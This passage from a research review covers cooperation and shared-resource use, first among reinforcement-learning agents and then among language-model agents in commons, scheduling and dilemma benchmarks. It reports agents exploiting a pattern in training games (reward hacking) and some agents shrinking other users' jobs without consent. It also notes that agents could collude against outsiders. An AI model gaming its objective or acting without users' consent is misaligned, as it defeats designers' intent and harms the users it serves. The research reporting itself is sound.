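|---|---|---|
| 0.33 | 3,646 | 416 |
| 0.29 | 4,173 | 374 |
| 0.25 | 4,613 | 439 |
| 0.22 | 4,289 | 674 |
| 0.18 | 4,313 | 504 |

Willis and colleagues put the level between 0.25 and 0.29. This corresponds to a weight α on the common welfare of between ⅔ and 1, slightly more than in Commons Harvest. But the total rises gradually here, so the estimate depends on a statistical cut-off. The researchers rejected 0.29 because its total was worse than the best one with a p-value of 0.06, below their cut-off of 0.1. They would have accepted it with the more common cut-off of 0.05.

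How training begins also matters. Groups of new agents that had never met others learned to cooperate even with an s slightly above the estimated level, though more slowly. A designer who can choose how training begins may therefore need less sharing.

In a recorded run of Clean Up, before the agents began exchanging rewards, three of them cleaned the river at the start and left as soon as apples appeared. By the end of training, one of the three had become a full-time cleaner that picked no apples. Such an agent's only reward comes from transfers. At s = 0.25, it would receive 12.5% of the total reward, while the six others would average 14.6% each. Agents can therefore end up with nearly equal rewards even when they divide the work extremely unequally.

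### Altruism with a fairness parameter

Wei, Ogura and colleagues (2022), in *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation*, combine sharing with a preference for equal outcomes. For two agents with returns R₁ and R₂, agent 1 maximises

(s × R₁^ρ + (1 − s) × R₂^ρ)^(1/ρ).

At ρ = 1, the formula is ordinary reward exchange. Lower values of ρ give more weight to the agent with the lower return. As ρ approaches 0, the formula becomes a weighted product, like the objective behind proportional fairness, and for very negative ρ only the lower return counts. The formula uses the rewards each agent collects from the current step onwards and treats positive and negative returns separately.

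Wei and colleagues tested two agents in a difficult version of Cleanup, where half of cleaning attempts failed. They first searched for good parameters, choosing s = 0.3 and ρ = 0.2, then ran each method ten times. In the table, equality is 1 when both agents get the same return or do the same amount of cleaning, and 0 when one agent gets all the return or does all the cleaning.

| Reward | Pair's reward per step | Equality of returns | Equality of cleaning | Runs in which both cleaned |
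|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own reward | 0.12 | 0.34 | 0.00 | 0 of 10 |
| Common reward | 0.18 | 0.06 | 0.00 | 0 of 10 |
| Inequity aversion | 0.14 | 0.60 | 0.22 | 2 of 10 |
| Altruism with fairness | 0.31 | 0.77 | 0.74 | 9 of 10 |

With a common reward, one agent did all the cleaning and the other picked nearly all the apples. With the combined utility, the agents did about the same amount of cleaning in total, but they shared the work and gained much more from it. In the ordinary version of Cleanup, where cleaning always works, both agents cleaned in only six of ten runs.

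In Harvest, with ρ = 0.6, the pair earned 0.72 per step, compared with 0.58 for a common reward, 0.49 for selfish agents and 0.43 for inequity aversion. Its harvest stayed almost constant throughout each game, whereas the other pairs ran short of apples towards the end. Equality was 0.96, slightly below the selfish pair's 0.99. These figures are less reliable than those for Cleanup because they come from only one random seed per method.

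In Cleanup, lowering s from 0.9 to 0.1 increased cleaning, but at the lowest values both measures of equality dropped sharply. Lowering ρ from 1 to −0.2 made returns and work more equal without changing the amount of cleaning. In Harvest, a low s prevented most of the decline, while varying ρ between 1 and −1 made little difference to groups of five. Even ρ = −10 did not fully stop the depletion, since agents can deplete an orchard while sharing it equally.

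The best value of s, 0.3, is surprisingly low. With two agents, keeping half is enough to make each maximise the total return, but at s = 0.3 each puts more than twice as much weight on the other's return as on its own. This weighting does not follow from any one-shot theorem. It may have helped these agents learn to clean but may not suit larger groups.

### Where the one-shot guarantees stop

In a one-shot game, if every agent's reward is the group's total welfare, any outcome that maximizes that welfare is an equilibrium. But in Commons Harvest, seven agents that effectively shared a reward together collected fewer apples than one trained agent did alone. Willis and colleagues point out that all seven would have been better off if one had followed the lone agent's policy while the other six stood idle in a corner. Their rewards gave them no reason to avoid this arrangement, but they would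 have had to find it together by trial and error.

Marginal contributions are also harder to use. In an orchard, the others see where an agent goes and react, so a baseline calculated from what they actually did depends on the agent's own actions and no longer cancels, as in the example of the leaders and their followers. Measuring contributions one step at a time, as in the wildfire simulation, avoids this but ignores delayed harm, so every apple counts as a contribution of 1, including the last one in a patch.

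Delayed effects can mislead agents even when their interests don't conflict. In a third game that Willis and colleagues tested, five agents ate mushrooms. A red mushroom gave a reward of 1 to the agent that ate it, and a green one gave 2, divided equally among all five. Eating a mushroom made more of the same colour grow. Green mushrooms were the better choice even for a selfish agent, because it would later get a share when others ate the new green ones. But this benefit came many steps after the immediate reward of 0.4, and agents that started in a full group ate almost only red mushrooms. Performance fell slightly as the agents shared more of their rewards.

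Limited sight makes it even harder for an agent to connect its actions with their results. In Cleanup, an agent cleaning the river sees only the squares around it, but the apples it makes possible grow elsewhere, where other agents collect them. Adding the other agents' rewards to its own gives it some credit for cleaning, but as Wei and colleagues note, this also adds noise from rewards it did not influence.

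Agents may also increase a designed reward in ways the designer did not want. Hughes and colleagues put two agents in separate rooms, one with twice as many apples as the other. The poorer agent had a button that removed all the apples the richer one had not yet collected. Selfish agents had no reason to press it. Agents with a penalty for being behind pressed it, although they gained no apples, because lowering the richer agent's return reduced the penalty, just as catching up would have.

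## Language-model agents drawing on a shared resource

The learning agents in the simulated orchards each had a programmed reward. Designers usually give a language-model agent its goal in a sentence instead, such as an instruction to maximise its own points or to keep one customer's electricity on. How the agent acts on that instruction also depends on habits the model learned in training. A designer can therefore influence what the agent pursues but cannot be sure that it maximises any particular function.

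Malenfant (2026), in *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models*, measured how closely such agents follow an assigned payoff. An agent can either earn 0.35 for itself or pay a cost k to uncover a hazard that threatens another agent. Uncovering the hazard is worth 1 to the team, and the agent receives a share α of that. Paying is in the agent's own interest only if

α > 0.35 + k,

but it is in the team's interest whenever 0.35 + k is below 1.

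GPT-5.6 Sol switched choices at almost exactly this threshold for all nine costs that Malenfant tried. Claude Fable 5 paid in 97.9% of the decisions where paying left it worse off, and Claude Opus 4.8 did so in 46.3%. Both Claude models had correctly answered every question about which choice would earn them more. Their written reasoning sometimes acknowledged the loss and prioritised the other agent's safety. The equilibrium results for designed utilities assume that agents maximise the utility the designer assigns. Sol nearly did so in this game, while Fable departed from it in ways that helped the team.

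### A fishery run by language models

GovSim, which Giorgio Piatti and colleagues published in 2024, is now often used to test language models in a commons. The agents play fishermen who alternate between choosing their catches simultaneously and discussing what to do. The fish they leave in the lake double before the next month, up to a limit, and the game ends after twelve months or when the stock collapses. If the limit is 100, five agents can each take 10 fish a month indefinitely. Most of the groups tested in 2024 failed to preserve the stock. Later studies that use the game, such as *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), also report the total catch, how unequally the agents shared it and how much they overused the lake.

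Newer models do better but still fail often. Rehm (2026), in *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, ran a harsher version with eight models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini. Each agent needs seven fish a month and drops out permanently if its catch and savings cannot cover them. Five agents need 35 fish a month, and the lake can supply 50. Even with this margin, only 72.5% of 40 groups still had a fishery and at least one agent after twelve months, and only 52.5% did so without any agent starving. When the lake's limit declined to 65 during the game, only 5% of the groups avoided starvation, although the early surplus was just large enough to cover the later shortage.

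A model can understand the problem and still not solve it. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) tested eleven models in a commons where some agents had more power than others, and separately asked the models to calculate regrowth and choose a sustainable harvest. GPT-4o and o3 answered these questions well and kept their resource alive for a long time. GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.3-70B and o4-mini answered several kinds of question almost perfectly, but their groups survived for less time.

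### Draining a shared energy reserve

A fishery can collapse because its users are selfish, short-sighted or poor at planning, and the collapse alone is not enough to tell which. To address this, *Draining the Energy Commons* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) compared language models with computed agents that were selfish by construction.

Four copies of one model each managed the electricity of one household. Each household needed 10 kWh at night and had 7.25 kWh left over from the day, so it was 2.75 kWh short. The four could cover their combined shortage of 11 kWh from a shared 60 kWh reserve, which began half full. In every round, each agent decided how much surplus to store, how much to give to the reserve, how much demand to switch off and how much energy to request. The public grid supplied any remaining shortage.

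Each agent was instructed to maintain its own supply for as long as the run lasted. The prompt included a note that heavy use of the reserve could reduce future capacity for the whole group, but no instruction to preserve the reserve or to cooperate. The agents could not communicate or see what the others had taken. Each run lasted 24 rounds, but the agents did not know this.

If the reserve holds S and its capacity is K, it regrows each day by

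rS(1 − S/K).

Regrowth peaks at rK/4, when the reserve is half full. The researchers varied only the rate r, so the same demand of 11 kWh was sometimes below this peak and sometimes above it. They measured the *reserve gap*, the average shortfall below the half-full level as a fraction of that level. The gap is 0 if the reserve never ends a round below half and 1 if it is always empty. The table gives averages over ten runs, followed by results for the computed agents.

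| | Regrowth up to 13.75 kWh | Up to 11 kWh | Up to 10 kWh | Up to 9.17 kWh |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0 | 0 | 0.132 | 0.394 |
| Gemini-3.1-flash-lite | 0 | 0.005 | 0.241 | 0.455 |
| Grok-4.3 | 0 | 0 | 0.355 | 0.576 |
| Selfish, discount factor 0.95 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Selfish, discount factor 0.90 | 0 | 0 | 0.356 | 0.582 |

All three models preserved the reserve when regrowth could match demand and overdrew it when regrowth could not. In the last column, 29 of the 30 runs practically emptied it. Under each model, households needed more than 93% of their grid energy in the second half of the run, so the agents had protected their early supply at the expense of their later supply.

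The computed agents minimised the sum of the energy they took from the grid and half of the demand they switched off, and gave no weight to one another's supply. With a discount factor of 0.95, which values service ten rounds away at 60% of service today, they preserved the reserve in every condition. With a factor of 0.90, which lowers that value to 35%, they drained it about as badly as Grok did. GPT's gaps correspond to a factor between 0.91 and 0.92. So selfishness alone does not explain the depletion. The models behaved as if they were also short-sighted, although Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues note that a poor grasp of regrowth or a failure to coordinate could produce the same pattern.

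The benchmark may underestimate how much selfish agents would overuse the reserve. Each computed agent had to choose constant fractions for the whole run, so it could not draw more when another held back. In the fish war, even patient rivals overfished because they could respond in this way. Selfish agents that adjusted to the level of the reserve might have drained it at a discount factor of 0.95 too.

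The run was also too short for most of the harm from the models' behaviour to appear. In the scarcest condition, keeping the reserve half full would have meant switching off about 1.8 kWh of demand per round, or 44 kWh over 24 rounds. The benchmark counts each kWh switched off as a cost of 0.5, for a total of 22. The models' grid energy cost between 17 and 40, plus the cost of any demand they switched off. So over 24 rounds, draining the reserve was not much worse than preserving it, and may have been cheaper for GPT. But an empty reserve does not regrow unless the agents refill it, so a longer run would have made the difference much larger.

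More reasoning helped only Gemini. In the scarcest condition, a higher reasoning setting cut Gemini's gap from 0.455 to 0.102 but hardly changed the gaps of GPT and Grok.

### Copies that choose alike

Ten harvesters can overshoot together when they all adjust at once, and copies of one language model are prone to the same problem because they reason alike. *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026) describes an experiment in which 50 GPT agents received a routing tip. When the tip came with a one-sentence warning that others might follow it, the agents crowded onto one road and left the other nearly empty. Average travel time rose from 64 to 95 minutes.

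Any agent on the crowded road could have saved 69 minutes by being the only one to switch, so this outcome was not an equilibrium. A bound on the price of anarchy applies to equilibria, so it does not limit how bad this outcome could be. Selfish drivers who responded correctly to one another would have done better.

Groups of people given the same tip and warning stayed close to an even split. In mixed groups, people increasingly took the road the agents avoided. With 15 agents and 5 people, the agents' trips averaged 80 minutes, compared with 44 minutes for the people's trips, so the users who delegated the choice would have borne most of the delay.

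Similar agents can also use too little of a shared resource. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) describes groups that left part of a resource unused even though all their members had evidence that there was more of it.

Changing how agents reason can help even when their payoffs stay the same. In *Theory of Scene*, Yuan, Fang and colleagues (2026) studied agents that cannot communicate and differ only in a public label, such as "Leader" or "Follower". A common method has each agent predict what the others will do and respond to that. Copies of one model make the same prediction and the same response, so their choices conflict, and conflict again after they all correct themselves. Yuan and colleagues instead had each agent work out a division of labour for the whole group and take the part that matched its label. In GovSim, this raised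 the total gain from 207 to 400 without giving the agents more information. However, the method also asks each agent what the task requires of the team, which may have led the agents to treat the group's result as their own aim.

### One agent for everyone, or one each

People often have separate agents because they want different things. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared having one agent act for all the users of a shared resource with giving each user their own agent. The study used up to five recent models in 77 scenarios. Paliskara and colleagues point out that people's agents already share resources in this way, for example when several of them add items to one DoorDash group order.

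In the first of four environments, 4 to 16 researchers shared an overnight budget of computing tokens that could not cover all their jobs. In the second, four programmers each wanted a fix merged before a software release, but there was not enough time to test them all. The third was a fully booked clinic, where an urgent patient could get a place only if an agent moved a routine appointment and rebooked the displaced patient. The table compares the results for two models when the separate agents could exchange messages.

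| Environment | Measure | One agent for all: Opus 5, Sonnet 5 | One agent each: Opus 5, Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token budget | Share of the best possible job value | 64%, 32% | 30%, 12% |
| Software release | Share of the best possible release value | 92%, 93% | 81%, 78% |
| Clinic | Urgent patient seen in time and displaced patient rebooked | 84%, 74% | 71%, 65% |

In the fourth environment, personal assistants arranged a shared meal, a restaurant visit or a trip, and one user had a special request, such as eating early because of a medication schedule. A single agent honoured this request about twice as often as a team did. Without messages, teams achieved only 7% of the best value in this environment and 2% in the one with the token budget.

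Some of the losses have causes other than greed. With the token budget, many agents did nothing, and the share of Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66% to 10% as teams grew from 4 to 16 members. Larger teams also spent more of the budget on work they never finished. Opus 5 agents never stopped or shrank another user's job without consent, while teams of GPT or Qwen agents did so between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run. The familiar conflict between total welfare and its division appears here too. Runs with such interference usually scored higher than other runs of the same scenario, but Opus 5 divided results more evenly among the users than the GPT models did.

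Adding a lead agent that directed the others and had no jobs of its own helped with the token budget. When the researchers also told the lead to rank jobs by value, teams serving 4 or 8 users did better than a single agent, but the largest teams did not. The software release didn't need a lead. Opus 5 agents that knew the release manager's order of priority came close to the 97% that teams with a lead achieved, and Sonnet 5 agents did too if the researchers also told them to drop the last fix. A common order of priority works much like a team utility, because it gives agents with different users the same measure of a good result.

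At the clinic, agents tended to offer urgent patients a later date or a place on a waiting list. Under stricter instructions, they had to book these patients the same day, act on information from other callers and finish the booking before ending the call. This raised the success rate to 95% for Opus 5 and 92% for Sonnet 5, well above the single agent's.

The personal assistants had a simpler problem, which was that the agent placing the order often hadn't read the special request. It had been sent the request in at least 94% of the runs but had read it in only 47% to 67% of them. When the order was blocked until the agent had read its messages, 73% of the failed Opus 5 runs succeeded, compared with 46% when they were rerun without changes. Giving one agent sole control of the order did no better than rerunning them.

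Unlike a team, the single agent serves everyone and sees every request, so part of the gap comes from differences in information. But when the Opus 5 team failed to book clinic patients in time after their details had arrived over several calls, some agent eventually had all the facts in 80% of cases. The successful repairs also depended on someone who could set priorities or change the platform, and agents that meet by chance may have no such person.

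### Telling agents to care about the group

The most direct equivalent of a new utility function is a new instruction to a language-model agent. Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, asked three models for strategies with either a "collective" or a "selfish" attitude, using four synonyms for each. Each model described a strategy in words and then turned it into a program, so the researchers could simulate groups of up to 256 agents without querying the models in every round. An owner could also inspect a strategy before using it.

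The effect of the instruction varied by model and by game. Of the three models, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite behaved most similarly under the two attitudes. For both Gemini and Claude Haiku 4.5, the difference between attitudes was much smaller in the game with a renewable resource than in the two games about contributing to a common good and to preventing a disaster. A word like "altruistic" therefore doesn't set a fixed weight on the common welfare, unlike the α a designer chooses.

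Willis, Zhao and colleagues then simulated 512 users who copied the model and attitude of others with higher payoffs. In larger groups, most users ended up with selfish agents and welfare was low. The resource game shows why group size matters. Each round, a restrained agent takes 1/(2n) of the stock and a greedy one takes twice as much. The stock fully recovers if all n agents are restrained. If one agent in a group of 4 is always greedy and the rest never are, it drives the stock below half its original level within 20 rounds and earns only 15% more than it would if it were restrained. In a group of 64, the stock stays above 98% and the greedy agent earns 97% more. Owners who can choose their agents' instructions therefore have the same incentive as the two owners in the harvesting game, but it is stronger in a large group.

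### Cooperation without a social instruction

Some models cooperate without being told to value the group. Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, gave six agents 40 units each and ten rounds to build a common fund of 120. If the fund fell short, a catastrophe destroyed all the agents' savings with probability p. Four of the five models contributed roughly an equal share, 20 units, at every positive level of risk. Four of the five also contributed when p was zero, although this could only reduce their savings.

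This habit protects the group when the risk is high and wastes money when it is low. At a risk of 10%, agents that pay 20 units keep 20. If nobody paid, each would keep 36 on average, so cooperation costs the group 44% of what it could have kept. Several models correctly said which choice had the higher expected payoff at each risk but still contributed the same amount. When a prompt stated that only the agent's own cash mattered, most models contributed less at zero risk. Only GPT-5.6 Luna then paid little at low risk and its full share at high risk.

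The habit of paying an exact share can also fail easily in groups of different agents. If five agents pay exactly their share and the sixth stops in the last round, the fund misses its target. Huynh and colleagues therefore warn against treating success among copies of one model as evidence that the model can adapt to others.

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, two versions of Gemini 3 Flash and a Qwen model nearly always defected in four other dilemmas, including the prisoner's dilemma and a public goods game. Only the older GPT-4o often cooperated. The instructions probably account for part of the difference from Huynh and colleagues' results. *CoopEval* tells every agent to maximise its own points, while their basic prompt gives the players no personal goal and states that the group "must" reach the target.

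Training may also give models some concern for each other. Cassel, Azarbal and Soligo (2026), in *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems*, observed five models in seven settings and found that Claude Opus 4.8 most often acted as if the welfare of other models mattered. For example, it was the most likely to support another agent that expressed distress. Both Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro showed stronger regard for members of their own model family, so such regard might protect a shared resource less well when the agents come from different companies. The researchers also warn that this regard could make misaligned agents more willing to help each other.

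### Training for a social aim

Automatic methods can search for instructions that produce good group results, but they may find a shortcut. Malenfant used GEPA, a method in which a model repeatedly rewrites its own prompt to raise a score. Before optimization, teams of Muse Spark 1.1 agents succeeded in 22.2% of games and paid to uncover the other agent's hazard 51.1% of the time. Afterwards, they succeeded in every game but paid only 0.3% of the time.

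The agents were rewarded for team success, but they had learned to exploit a pattern in the training games. The dangerous option was always the one that looked most valuable, so they could avoid it without helping each other. When Malenfant removed this pattern, success fell to 12.5%, and when the least valuable option became the dangerous one, it fell to zero.

Malenfant's alternative, CREDIT, replays the same situation with and without the costly act of helping and rewards the difference the act makes, which is close to a marginal contribution. It also pairs situations that look identical but have different hidden hazards, so the agents cannot rely on appearances. The resulting agents kept paying for information under all three patterns. Muse Spark and Opus 4.8 then used the information almost perfectly, while smaller open models often failed to act on a warning they received.

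Fine-tuning changes the model itself instead of its prompt. *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) trained two versions of GPT-4o on examples generated from explicit utility functions. One function counted only the agent's own payoff, and the other added a moral term with a weight of 0.5. In trust games, the moral version almost always invested in its partner and reciprocated in 88% of cases. It always offered an equal split when dividing a sum. But both versions sometimes chose actions that did not fit their stated beliefs about the partner, so neither perfectly maximised the utility function behind its training.

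There is some evidence that such training carries over to new games. Elizaveta Tennant and colleagues fine-tuned a small open model on a repeated prisoner's dilemma with rewards for moral conduct, and some of the strategies it learned also appeared in other simple two-player games. A renewable resource with many users is a much harder test, because each agent has to hold back even when the resource is scarce, the benefits of restraint are delayed, and its own overuse would hardly be noticed in the group.

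### Contracts, mediators and laws

Tewolde and colleagues see a further weakness in social prompts and moral fine-tuning, because someone has to choose to use them and a user may prefer an agent that wins. CoopEval therefore leaves the agents selfish and changes the game in four ways. Agents may meet the same partner repeatedly, or meet new partners whose past behaviour they can see. They may delegate their decision to a mediator, whose public plan depends on which other agents also delegate. Or they may sign a contract that sets payments between them based on their actions.

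In theory, each of these can make cooperation an equilibrium if repeated games are likely enough to continue and records of past behaviour go back far enough. Universal defection also remains an equilibrium. The table gives the average payoff on a scale where 0 means that everyone defects and 1 means that everyone cooperates. The last column shows the average payoff after models that earn more have gradually replaced those that earn less.

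| Arrangement | Equal mix of six models | After selection for high payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Repeated play with the same partner | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| New partners, with their records | 0.32 | not measured |
| New partners, with their records and their partners' records | 0.23 | not measured |
| Mediator | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contract | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Selection removed the models that failed to cooperate when there was repeated play, a mediator or a contract, but without any arrangement it eliminated what little cooperation there was. Records of past behaviour worked poorly, and more detailed records worked worse. The models even cooperated less with partners who had just cooperated than with partners who had no history.

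The contracts resemble the balanced charges that an operator can impose, except that the agents wrote them. Each agent proposed a contract, and the group voted. In the public goods game, 94% of the proposals made cooperation at least as good as defection for each agent, whatever the others did. However, these games are far simpler than a fishery, with two or three players, a short table of payoffs, and a system that enforces every contract. Tewolde and colleagues also caution that agents could use the same tools to collude against outsiders.

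Rehm let agents govern a fishery over many rounds. After each harvest, the five agents could propose laws, written as short computer programs, that set catch limits or penalties, moved savings between agents, or expelled a member. Software tested each proposal, and a law that won a majority vote applied from then on. The next table gives the percentage of groups that reached the end without any agent starving.

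| | Limit stays at 100 | Limit falls to 65 | Limit falls to 56 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No laws | 52.5% | 5% | 0% |
| Agents make laws | 75% | 5% | 2.5% |
| Laws and more reasoning | not tested | not tested | 27.5% |
| Laws and a stocked treasury | not tested | not tested | 27.5% |

Laws seemed to help when fish were plentiful, but the improvement was not statistically significant after correcting for multiple comparisons. They made little difference when fish were scarce. At a limit of 56, the lake can supply only 28 fish a month, enough for four agents. Groups without a treasury could save most of their members only by expelling one in time. They often drafted laws to do this but rarely passed them. Of all proposals, 16.9% named an agent to expel, and only 1.6% of those passed.

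The two improvements in the last column have the same score because the measure counts only starvation, but their consequences differed. All eleven successful groups with more reasoning had reduced their membership, while ten of the eleven successful groups with a treasury had kept all five agents by sharing its contents.

The agents' willingness to accept a sacrifice also depended heavily on wording. Rehm kept a law and the state of the lake fixed and varied one sentence added to the prompt. Agents' approval of their own removal ranged from 2.5% to 91%, depending on the sentence. Reminders of a duty to the community raised approval, and a note that removal required due process lowered it. In another test, voters approved a law 8% of the time when the preview named the agent it would remove immediately, and 55% of the time when the removal lay in the future and the preview named nobody. A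 gap remained when voters were shown the full program, even though most of them described the removal in their own words.
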